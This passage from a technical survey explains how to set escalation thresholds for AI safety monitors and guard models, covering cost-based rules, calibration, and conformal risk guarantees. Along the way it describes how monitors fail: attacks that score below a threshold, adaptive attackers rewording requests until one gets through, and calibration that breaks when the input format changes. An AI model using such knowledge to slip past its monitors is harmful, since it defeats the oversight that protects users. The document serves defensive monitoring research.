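Many published curves come from tests in which harm is common. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests language models as monitors on seven datasets with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. For one model, Gemma-2-9B, escalating the half of the items it is least confident about cuts the error rate from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the rest. Its confidence therefore helps to find errors, but these error rates would not hold in traffic where one action in a thousand is harmful.

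The best model can change too. Among the models Hu compares, OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful items but rarely flags harmless ones. It has the lowest expected cost when at most 5% of content is harmful, unless a miss costs much more than a false alarm.

### Groups that gain less from abstention

A curve for all traffic can improve while results for part of that traffic get worse. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets where a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer, then grouped the cases by label and cue. In a dataset of chest X-rays, for example, most patients with fluid around the lungs also have a visible tube or other device, so a classifier can learn to look for the device and miss the fluid in patients who have not been treated yet.

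Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less or got worse. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the classifier predicts hair color from photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as abstention increased. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity and the closest of the five to a safety monitor's work, the worst group's accuracy rose at some coverage levels and fell at others.

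The explanation is the same as for monitor A at low coverage. Abstention removes low-confidence verdicts, so a group whose errors are mostly high-confidence loses correct verdicts and keeps the errors. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same total numbers of right and wrong verdicts but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst group.

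Group DRO, a training method that aims for similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, largely solved the problem in their experiments. With this method, accuracy rose in every group as the classifier abstained more. It requires group labels during training, which developers do not always have.

For a safety monitor, the groups could be languages, types of attack or the tools an agent uses. The overall miss rate can fall while the monitor still misses an attack that reliably scores below the band. Developers should therefore plot the miss rate for each group that has enough harmful test cases to measure it.

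### Deriving the thresholds from costs

The curves show which combinations of errors and escalations are available. Choosing among them requires a view of what each outcome costs. Suppose that a review costs 1 unit, blocking a harmless action costs 5 and allowing a harmful one costs 1,000. Suppose also that correct verdicts cost nothing and that reviewers are always right. If an action has probability *p* of being harmful, the expected costs are:

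- 1,000*p* for allowing it
- 5(1 − *p*) for blocking it
- 1 for escalating it

Escalating has a lower expected loss than allowing when 1,000*p* > 1, which means *p* is above 0.001. It has a lower expected loss than blocking when 5(1 − *p*) > 1, which means *p* is below 0.8. The monitor should therefore allow actions with *p* below 0.001, block those with *p* above 0.8 and escalate the rest.

In general, if a review costs *r*, a miss *m* and a false block *b*, the lower threshold is *r*/*m* and the upper one is 1 − *r*/*b*. When *m* and *b* both equal 1, this is Chow's original rule. The band is far from symmetric here because a miss costs 200 times as much as a false block. If a review costs more than about 4.98 units, the band disappears, and the monitor should block everything above a single cutoff of about 0.005 and allow the rest.

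The upper threshold depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers are perfect. If they let through 10% of the harmful actions they see, escalating costs 1 + 100*p*, because each miss still costs 1,000. The lower threshold barely changes, to 0.0011, but the upper one falls from 0.8 to about 0.04. Above that level, blocking an action has a lower expected cost than escalating it. Developers who set thresholds from costs should therefore include an estimate of the reviewers' error rate.

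The rule also ignores how many reviews the staff can handle. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that when a developer fixes the coverage instead of the cost of a review, the best classifier still abstains on the cases where its verdict has the highest expected cost. In the example, a developer with too few reviewers can act as if a review cost 2 units, which narrows the band to between 0.002 and 0.6, and keep raising this assumed cost until the queue is short enough. Each assumed cost gives the best pair of thresholds for its escalation rate, so the same procedure can supply the points for the miss and false-alarm curves. Some metrics build in a fixed review quota, as the section on human reviewers explains.

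### Why the rule needs accurate probabilities

These thresholds make sense only if the monitor's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 0.1% of actions scored 0.001 are harmful, and about 80% of those scored 0.8. Suppose a monitor gives 100,000 actions a score of 0.0005, but 0.5% of them are harmful. The rule allows all of them, including 500 harmful ones, at a cost of 500,000 units. Reviewing them all would have cost 100,000 units.

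*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are very inaccurate, and that separate thresholds for each class are a better choice. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a related method that doesn't use probabilities. The developer tries different pairs of thresholds on labelled cases, adds up the penalties for errors and rejections, and keeps the pair with the lowest total.

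Applied to the four settings of the invented monitor, this method gives the following daily costs:

| Escalation rate | Misses | False blocks | Reviews | Total cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 300,000 | 7,500 | 0 | 307,500 |
| 0.5% | 150,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 161,000 |
| 2.035% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 20,350 | 75,350 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4,500 | 100,000 | 114,500 |

The original band has the lowest cost of the four. This result requires harmful actions to tend to score higher than harmless ones, but no more than that from the scores. It also depends on how common harmful actions are. If they were a tenth as frequent, the 0.5% setting would have the lowest cost, so a developer who uses a balanced test set must first reweight the counts to match real traffic. Minimizing cost on past cases also doesn't guarantee any particular error rate on future ones. The methods in the next section aim to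 provide that guarantee.

### How well guard models are calibrated

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, often into ten bins, and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. If the verdicts in a bin average 95% confidence but only 80% are correct, the gap is 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin.

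In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for judging prompts and 11.4% for judging replies. The models were mostly overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. On prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%, a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are harmful. A guard can thus be good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones even when its probabilities are too inaccurate for setting a cost-based band.

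Newer guards are better on some tests. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to compare how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text, rather than to predict the label directly. Its average calibration error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, though Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones. They also report how often each guard is wrong while more than 90% confident. This figure is useful for systems that escalate, because escalating only mid-range scores will not catch those errors.

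The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a constant fitted on labelled data. A constant above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5 without changing their order. In Hu's tests of six general-purpose language models, the best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With a constant of 9, a harm score of 0.001 becomes 0.32. Under the cost-based rule, this would move a case from the border of being allowed to well inside the band.

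Scaling keeps the order the same, so it doesn't change AURC, AUGRC or the error rate at a given coverage. A well-calibrated model can also be a poor monitor. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest calibration error of the six models but missed 54% of harmful items.

Scaling is less reliable on data unlike the data used to fit it. Hu fitted the constant on half of the test items and measured the result on the other half. Liu and colleagues used a harder and more realistic test, fitting the constant on one dataset and applying it to the others, and the gains were small. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, but the error of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard for replies, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

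A change in format can harm a guard's calibration more than a change of topic. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on agent logs and on policies supplied with the input, and every public guard had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. They then trained a small guard on 1,000 cases, each rewritten as prompts, conversations and agent logs, and penalized overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Its calibration error on the unfamiliar formats was on average 35 points lower than that of the model they started from. Developers who move a guard from chat to agent actions should therefore expect to set its thresholds again.

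Some guards have no usable middle range of scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons before answering. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after scaling. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were zero or one, so moving the thresholds hardly changes which cases it escalates. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

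A monitor can have a low calibration error and still be poorly calibrated near the threshold that matters most in the example. With ten equal-width bins, every case with a harm score below 0.1 falls into the bin for confidence above 90%, so the calibration error cannot show whether a score of 0.001 means one harmful case in a thousand. Checking this directly requires many labelled cases. If the monitor is calibrated, about 10 of every 10,000 actions scored close to 0.001 will be harmful, but a count of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. A developer who reports a cost-based lower threshold should state how many labelled cases near it support the estimate.

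## Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Cost-based thresholds need accurate probabilities, which many guard models do not provide. Another approach is to choose a maximum error rate first, such as a 5% miss rate, and then find a threshold that meets it by counting errors on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the developer keeps out of training. The resulting bound holds even if the scores are poor or are not probabilities.

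The bound requires exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and future cases come from the same source in the same way, so their order carries no information. The methods below differ in what they guarantee under this assumption.

### A bound on the average miss rate

Suppose a developer has 199 harmful calibration cases and wants a miss rate of at most 5%. The monitor misses a harmful case when it scores at or below the lower threshold *t*₀, so raising *t*₀ can only add misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing it. If *n* is the number of harmful calibration cases, *k* the number of them that the monitor would miss, and α the target, the developer picks the highest *t*₀ for which

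(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 199 cases and a 5% target, the rule allows 9 misses, because (9 + 1) / 200 = 5%. The threshold is therefore just below the tenth-lowest score among the harmful cases.

This works because the next harmful case is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, from the lowest score to the highest, provided that it and the other 199 are exchangeable. The monitor misses it only if it ranks among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

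That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A set that happens to contain few low-scoring attacks gives a threshold that is too high. With 199 cases, the true miss rate would exceed 5% for about 46% of calibration sets, and it would exceed 7.8% for one set in twenty. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw similar variation when they used the rule to limit the share of polyp pixels that a model missed in medical images. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

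The rule also works for losses other than a simple hit or miss, such as the share of harmful steps that a monitor overlooks in a long task. The general condition is

*n*/(*n* + 1) · *R̂* + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *R̂* is the average loss on the calibration set and *B* is the largest loss a single case can have. The second term treats the unseen case as the worst possible one. If no threshold meets the condition, the rule returns the safest setting available.

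### Why the loss must move in one direction

The general proof compares the chosen threshold with the one a developer would choose after also seeing the next case's label. The rule assigns that case the highest possible loss, so the chosen threshold is at least as safe as the other. Its loss is therefore no higher, provided that loss never rises as the threshold becomes safer. Without that condition, the safer threshold may have a higher loss, and the proof fails.

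Raising the threshold steadily moves the miss rate in one direction because its denominator, all harmful cases, stays fixed. Selective risk can reverse direction because its denominator, the cases the monitor decides, changes with the threshold. For monitor A in the previous section, selective risk fell from 100% to 12.5% and then rose to 30% as coverage grew. Guarantees that cover only the accepted verdicts therefore need other methods, which the next section describes.

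*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyzes an example of the failure. Suppose that the true error rate is 10% at every candidate threshold except the safest, where it is zero, and that errors at different thresholds are independent. With 199 calibration cases and a 5% target, each bad threshold has about a 0.4% chance of looking acceptable. If there are 100 bad thresholds, the rule usually rejects them all, and the expected error rate is 3.1%. If there are 1,000, the rule almost always selects one that looks acceptable by chance, and the expected error rate is 9.8%.

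Neighboring thresholds on a real monitor give nearly the same verdicts, so the problem will usually be milder. For losses between 0 and 1, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the target by at most order √(ln *m* / *n*), where *m* is the number of candidate thresholds and *n* is the number of calibration cases. With 100 thresholds, the bound is 5.6 percentage points above the target for 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 points above it for 10,000, and both margins are too wide for a 1% target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead bases the margin on how much the expected loss changes when one case enters or leaves the calibration set.

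### A bound with a stated probability

A developer who calibrates a monitor once usually cares more about the miss rate at the resulting threshold than about the average miss rate over the thresholds that other calibration sets could have produced. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for that single threshold. For each threshold, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the true miss rate, then picks the highest threshold for which this bound, and the bound at every safer threshold, is below the target α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold's true miss rate is at most α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee can fail only if the developer draws a bad calibration set, which happens with probability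 at most δ.

When each case is simply a hit or a miss, the binomial distribution gives an exact bound. A threshold with *k* misses passes if

P(Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *k*) ≤ δ

If the true miss rate were 5%, a set of 199 harmful cases would produce 4 or fewer misses 2.7% of the time, and 5 or fewer 6.4% of the time. At 95% confidence, the developer can therefore accept 4 misses but not 5.

Checking many thresholds does not require a stricter test here, again because the miss rate moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Consider the threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly 5%. A developer who ends up with a riskier threshold must also have accepted this one, which happens only if its confidence bound was too low. The procedure therefore depends on that single bound being right.

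For hit-or-miss losses, *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that this method and the ordinary conformal one produce identical prediction regions when their settings match. In the example, conformal risk control with a target of 2.5% would also tolerate 4 misses in 199, since (4 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 2.5%. The extra confidence therefore halves the average miss rate, but the monitor has to escalate more cases.

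A looser bound allows fewer misses for the same target. Bates and colleagues recommend always using the exact binomial bound for losses that are either 0 or 1, such as misses. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which they designed for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, would allow only 3 misses here. The simplest version of Hoeffding's inequality adds 8.7 percentage points to the observed rate, so no threshold could meet a 5% target, even with zero misses.

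### How many harmful cases a target requires

Each method has a minimum sample size, below which even a threshold with no misses fails. For conformal risk control, 1/(*n* + 1) must be at most α. For the binomial bound, (1 − α)ⁿ must be at most δ.

| Target miss rate | Harmful cases for a bound on average | Harmful cases for a bound with 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
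| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these minimums, the threshold must be below the score of every harmful calibration case. A single odd or mislabeled case with a very low score can therefore make the monitor escalate much of its traffic. A larger calibration set allows some misses: with 1,999 harmful cases, for example, conformal risk control allows 19 at a 1% target.

Harmful cases also take a lot of labeling to find. In the invented monitor's traffic, one action in a thousand is harmful, so collecting 2,995 harmful cases by random sampling would mean labeling about three million actions. Developers therefore often use synthetic attacks or attacks written by testers. The bound then applies to harmful cases like those, and real users may behave differently.

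### Testing each threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. This removes the need for a loss that moves in one direction. The method has three steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its true error rate exceeds α.
2. Calculate a p-value for each threshold. For the miss rate, this is the binomial probability given above.
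3. Keep the thresholds that pass, using a correction that limits the chance of accepting any bad one to δ.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and δ at 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.0005, which allows 1 miss in 199. Fixed-sequence testing is usually better for a monitor. The developer starts at the safest threshold, moves toward riskier ones, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, so the limit on misses is again 4.

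The table compares the methods on 199 harmful cases with a 5% target. It assumes that no two cases have the same score and that each method can use its full allowance of misses.

| Method | Misses allowed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 46% |
| Exact binomial bound, or fixed-sequence testing | 4 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
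| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | 3 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 1 | 1.0% | 0.04% |

Learn-then-Test is most useful when several limits must hold at once. A developer might want a miss rate below 5% and an escalation rate below 3%, but lowering *t*₀ lowers one rate and raises the other. A threshold passes only if it passes both tests, so its p-value is the larger of the two. If none passes, the method returns no threshold, which means the data do not support both limits.

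Angelopoulos and colleagues also set two thresholds together on CIFAR-10 photographs. One controlled a filter that abstained on unfamiliar images, and the other controlled the set of labels returned for the rest. They limited wrongful abstentions to 5% and wrong label sets to 1%, and the filter still caught more than 99% of images from a different dataset. A safety monitor could pair a novelty filter with its score in the same way, but attacks designed to look ordinary would be harder to catch than photographs from another dataset.

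Developers may want to see how misses trade off against escalations before they choose a target. They can choose among the thresholds that Learn-then-Test has accepted, but trying several targets and keeping the best result invalidates the stated confidence. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) lets developers choose the target after seeing the tradeoff, by using bounds that hold for all thresholds simultaneously. Such bounds can be loose, and one that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested in *Learn then Test* performed poorly.

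### Two thresholds and three outcomes

A second threshold, *t*₁, can limit false alarms. The developer picks the lowest *t*₁ for which the number of harmless calibration cases scoring at or above it, plus one, is at most α(*n* + 1). With 9,999 harmless cases and a target of 0.1%, this again allows 9 errors. Together, *t*₀ and *t*₁ form a two-sided band. The invented monitor's band, with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.10%, could have been set this way.

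If each threshold has a bound with 95% confidence, the two bounds are guaranteed to hold together with only 90% confidence, because either could fail. Raising each to 97.5% restores 95% overall, but lowers the number of misses allowed in 199 harmful cases from 4 to 3. If *t*₀ is above *t*₁, the monitor separates the classes well enough for a single cutoff between the two thresholds to meet both limits, so it does not need to escalate.

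Conformal prediction sets lead to the same band. The set for a new case includes "harmful" unless the case scores lower than nearly all harmful calibration cases, and "harmless" unless it scores higher than nearly all harmless ones.

| Labels in the set | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Allow |
| Harmful | Block |
| Harmless and harmful | Escalate |
| Neither | Escalate |

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) applies such a rule to online comments. A human moderator reviews any comment whose set contains both "toxic" and "non-toxic". The system also predicts how much human annotators would disagree about a comment, and moderators can set how much predicted disagreement triggers a review.

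The set coverage guarantee must hold separately for each class, because a guarantee averaged over all cases can leave a rare class with very low set coverage (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016, *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*). If one action in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that always returns "harmless" has an overall set coverage of 99.9% but misses every harmful action.

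Empty sets arise when the thresholds cross, or when a monitor has a separate score for each label and a case resembles neither class. Always assigning empty sets to one class keeps both error bounds valid, but if that class is "harmless", the monitor would allow the unfamiliar cases that most need a second look. Escalating all cases with empty sets instead adds no errors to the monitor's automatic decisions.

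However, escalation also makes these guarantees easy to satisfy. A monitor that escalates everything makes no automatic errors, so it meets any limit on them. Even a monitor with random scores can meet a 5% limit on misses and a 0.1% limit on false alarms by allowing 5% of all cases, blocking 0.1% and escalating the other 94.9%. On a million actions a day, that means 949,000 reviews, compared with 20,350 for the invented monitor with the same two limits. Without the escalation rate, readers can't tell from an error guarantee whether a monitor is good or useless.

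Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, minimize abstention subject to a limit on each class's error rate. They describe abstention as the trade-off for controlling both errors. They also prove that the gap between the abstention rate a developer can reach with *n* labelled cases and the lowest possible rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, and that no method can do much better in the worst case.

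### Risk control on language-model output

Schirmer and colleagues tested conformal risk control and the upper-confidence-bound method on text while a model was writing it. One low-scoring step flags the whole sequence, so they could calibrate on each sequence's lowest score. The bound then applies to the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a sequence, regardless of its length.

| Data | What counts as unsafe | Source of the safety score |
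|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of mathematics problems | A wrong final answer | A model that rates each reasoning step |
| FineHarm, single replies to users | A harmful reply | A small model fine-tuned to judge text token by token |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | A successful attack by a tester | Llama Guard, a published guard model |

For MATH, they monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a much weaker Mistral model, which solved 26%. They compared their two methods with two versions of e-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues published in 2025. E-valuator estimates how the scores at each step are distributed in safe and unsafe sequences, then uses a sequential hypothesis test to decide when the evidence that a sequence is unsafe is strong enough.

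Both simple methods kept false alarms within their targets on all three datasets. One version of e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on the Mistral answers. Power is the share of unsafe sequences that a monitor flags. On FineHarm, the simple methods had the highest power, close to 1. On the red-teaming conversations, the other version of e-valuator had the highest power, but it stayed below 0.8.

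Schirmer and colleagues attribute this gap to the scores, since the FineHarm scorer had been trained on that dataset and Llama Guard had not been trained on the conversations. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. In a cleaner test on the Mistral answers, they replaced the step-rating model with the probabilities that Mistral itself gave to its tokens, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. At the same false-alarm target of about 30%, power fell from above 0.9 to around 0.5.

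The simple methods raised their alarms earlier than e-valuator. Detection delay is the share of a sequence that the model has already produced when a correct alarm comes. On MATH, the simple methods had a delay of about half the sequence. An earlier alarm exposes the user to less harmful text, but if it comes halfway through a reply, the user has already seen the first half unless the system holds the text back.

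They also calibrated the threshold to limit misses on MATH. The miss rate stayed within its target, but at low targets the false-alarm rate was high, especially for Claude. With one threshold, a developer can limit only one of the two error rates. Adding a second threshold and escalating the cases between them would limit both, and the excess false alarms would be sent for review instead.

These experiments are stronger evidence for the mathematics than for the monitors' readiness for use. The token-probability experiment used targets from 5% to 50%, whereas Claude Code's full system blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. The calibration and test data also came from the same datasets, so they were close to exchangeable by design.

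### When future cases differ from the calibration set

A miss-rate bound calibrated only on harmful cases still holds if such cases become more or less common in real traffic, although twice as many attacks will mean twice as many misses. The bound may not hold if the kind of harm changes. Suppose 3% of next month's harmful cases use a new technique that always scores below *t*₀, while the rest look like the calibration set. A miss rate of 5% then becomes 0.97 × 5% + 3%, or about 7.9%.

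More generally, the expected miss rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new harmful cases, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. This limit is informative only if the developer can estimate the distance, which is hard to do in advance for a new attack. If 199 calibration prompts are variations on a dozen attacks, the calculated confidence is also too high, because the prompts carry much less information than 199 independent cases.

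Weighting the calibration cases can correct for some changes in traffic. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al.) weights each case by how common its type is in the new traffic relative to the old. Suppose 150 of the 199 harmful calibration cases are chat requests and 49 are agent actions, but agent actions now make up three quarters of harmful traffic. Each agent action gets a weight of about 3.05 and each chat request about 0.33. With a 5% target, the rule allows at most two misses among the calibration set's agent actions when the next case is an agent action. If a type of case is so underrepresented that the weight of one such case exceeds about a nineteenth of the calibration set's total weight, no threshold meets the target, and the monitor must escalate.

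Weighting cannot help with an attack that has no counterpart in the calibration set. The weights are also uncertain. Developers can estimate them from unlabelled traffic by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, but nearly all of that traffic is harmless, so the classifier may learn little about how the harmful part has changed. Weighting also assumes that cases that look the same are as likely to be harmful as before.

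**Recalibration** on recent cases is the more direct remedy, but it requires fresh labels. Reviewers mostly see escalated cases, and a calibration set built from those leaves out the harmful cases the monitor allowed. The new threshold would seem safer than it is, so the developer also needs labels for a sample of allowed cases. Each new calibration set also adds another chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. If a developer recalibrates every month and each bound fails with the full 5% probability, the chance of at least one bad threshold in a year is about 46%.

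**Users who adapt** to the monitor are a harder problem. Even without learning anything, an attacker who tries 20 independent rewordings, each with a 5% chance of getting through, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better. In principle, a developer can calibrate on the worst version of each attack by replacing the attack's score with the lowest score any permitted change could produce. Bates and colleagues note that this would be statistically valid but would need advances in computation. The developer would also have to define which changes are permitted, and there is no obvious limit to the ways to reword a request.

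### Groups that an average hides

A monitor that misses 5% of all harmful cases could miss none of the attacks in English and half of those in another language, if attacks in that language make up a tenth of the total. The bound allows this even when exchangeability holds, because it applies only to the average miss rate.

Developers can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, or find the threshold that each group needs and use the safest one for all groups. The second option limits the average miss rate in every group but escalates more cases. Both options require harmful cases from every group. For ten types of attack and a 1% target, developers need at least 990 cases in total to bound the average miss rate for each type, or 2,990 to bound each type's miss rate separately with 95% confidence. For 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold together, a Bonferroni correction raises the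 minimum to 528 cases per type, or 5,280 in total. Developers must also know the groups in advance, so neither option protects against a type of attack that nobody has thought to label.

If the inputs vary continuously and the method makes no assumptions about the data, shrinking the groups until the guarantee applies to each individual case would force the monitor to escalate everything. Sadinle and colleagues cite an earlier result by Lei and Wasserman that, under these conditions, only sets containing every label could satisfy such a guarantee.

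## Guarantees that cover only the accepted verdicts

A developer can also guarantee a maximum error rate for the verdicts a monitor gives, excluding the cases it escalates. A 10% limit on this error rate, called selective risk, means that at most one verdict in ten is wrong. Much of the research on this kind of guarantee concerns LLM judges, which are language models that compare or grade other models' answers in place of human annotators.

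Guarantees that look similar can use different denominators. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) also let judges abstain, but they count each abstention as a case without an error, so their limit applies to generalized risk. Under a 10% limit on generalized risk, a judge that decides only 20% of cases could get half of its verdicts wrong. A 10% limit on selective risk would rule this out, but it is harder to prove.

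### Why a stricter threshold can raise the error rate

Selective risk can rise as the confidence threshold gets stricter, as it did for monitor A, whose most confident verdict was wrong. Suppose the judge makes 5 errors among its 50 most confident verdicts on a calibration set of 1,000 cases, and 20 among the other 950. Its selective risk is 2.5% if it gives all 1,000 verdicts and 10% if it gives only the 50 most confident.

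Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a stricter confidence threshold gives lower agreement with human choices when a model picks the best of several answers. They calculated agreement at 20 thresholds and compared the thresholds in pairs. When Qwen2.5-72B chose among summaries, the stricter threshold had lower agreement in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with 20. A random order would give about 50%. More candidates spread the model's probability more thinly, which distorts its confidence. A monitor with two labels avoids this problem, but mislabeled cases or a new kind of attack can still put errors among its most confident verdicts.

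### Finding a threshold when risk rises and falls

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) sort the calibration cases by confidence and run a binary search for a confidence threshold. At each step they calculate an exact binomial upper bound on selective risk, then lower the threshold if the bound is within the limit and raise it if not. With 5,000 cases the search takes 13 steps, so they divide the permitted failure probability by 13 instead of by the number of possible thresholds.

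These guarantees assume nothing about the confidence score. But if the score doesn't separate errors from correct verdicts well, the search for a threshold can end at one whose error bound is above the developer's limit. The guarantee applies to the bound that the algorithm returns, so developers should report that bound. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a network with 93.5% accuracy could decide 78.6% of cases under a 1% error limit with 99.9% confidence. Its error rate on the test cases it decided was 0.92%.

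Fixed-sequence testing, which starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure, also works when selective risk rises and falls along the sequence. The developer can end up with a threshold that breaks the risk limit only by accepting the earliest such threshold in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, confirms that the method needs no assumption about how the risks are ordered.

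An uneven risk curve can still reduce coverage. In the example above, with a 5% limit, a sequence that started with the top 50 verdicts would stop there, although the full 1,000 would pass easily. The sequence also can't start at too high a threshold. At a 10% limit and 95% confidence, a threshold that accepts fewer than 29 calibration cases fails even if every verdict is right.

### Agreement with human annotators

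*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses fixed-sequence testing to guarantee a minimum rate of agreement between a judge and human annotators on the comparisons the judge decides. The judge is given two answers to the same request and predicts which one people will prefer. The guarantee treats human preference as correct, so it does not cover mistakes by the annotators.

The judges' own probabilities were too overconfident to be a good confidence signal. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the expected calibration error was 21.7%. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge five times, each time with five example choices from a different annotator, and averaged the probabilities. This method, Simulated Annotators, cut the calibration error to 9.5%. Most of the gain seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, because the error rose only to 11.3%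 when they replaced the annotators' choices with random ones.

They build a cascade from Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in which each judge evaluates only the cases that the cheaper ones left undecided. They calibrate each threshold on those cases and give each judge a third of the permitted failure probability. The cascade's selective risk is a weighted average of the three judges' selective risks, so it stays within the limit if all three do.

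The table shows the results over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test cases. The guarantee should hold in at least 90% of the splits.

| Dataset | Promised agreement | Coverage | Splits in which the promise held |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (user requests) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, one prompt per judge | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
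| Auto-J (a test of LLM judges) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4 decided every case, it reached only 77.8% agreement on Chatbot Arena and 63.2% on Auto-J. The guarantee also depends on setting the threshold with a statistical margin. On TL;DR, Jung and colleagues chose GPT-4's threshold so that the observed error just met the limit. Coverage was 57.7%, but the guarantee held in only 47.5% of splits.

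The extra prompts added little coverage for their price. On Chatbot Arena at 85% agreement, going from one prompt per judge to five raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2%, but it also raised the cost of calls to OpenAI's models from 0.66 to 2.85 times the cost of asking GPT-4 once about every case.

The cascade tended to abstain on cases where people disagreed. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on cases the cascade left undecided, compared with 90.2% on cases it decided. A single reviewer will therefore be less reliable on the undecided cases than their accuracy on ordinary cases would suggest.

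### Coverage at each error limit

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) give a weaker guarantee in exchange for more coverage. Their error limit is meant to hold on average over calibration sets, as in conformal risk control. With 200 accepted calibration cases and a 10% limit, their rule allows 19 errors, while an exact binomial bound with 95% confidence allows 12. To measure confidence, they ask the judge about each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the two probabilities, so a judge that always favors the first answer gets a confidence near 50%.

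Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, test judges that decide whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. An unsure judge searches the web and tries again, and abstains if it is still unsure. The two attempts have separate thresholds.

The table gives coverage at five limits on selective risk. The first two rows come from *SCOPE* and the others from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*.

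| Test | Judge | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
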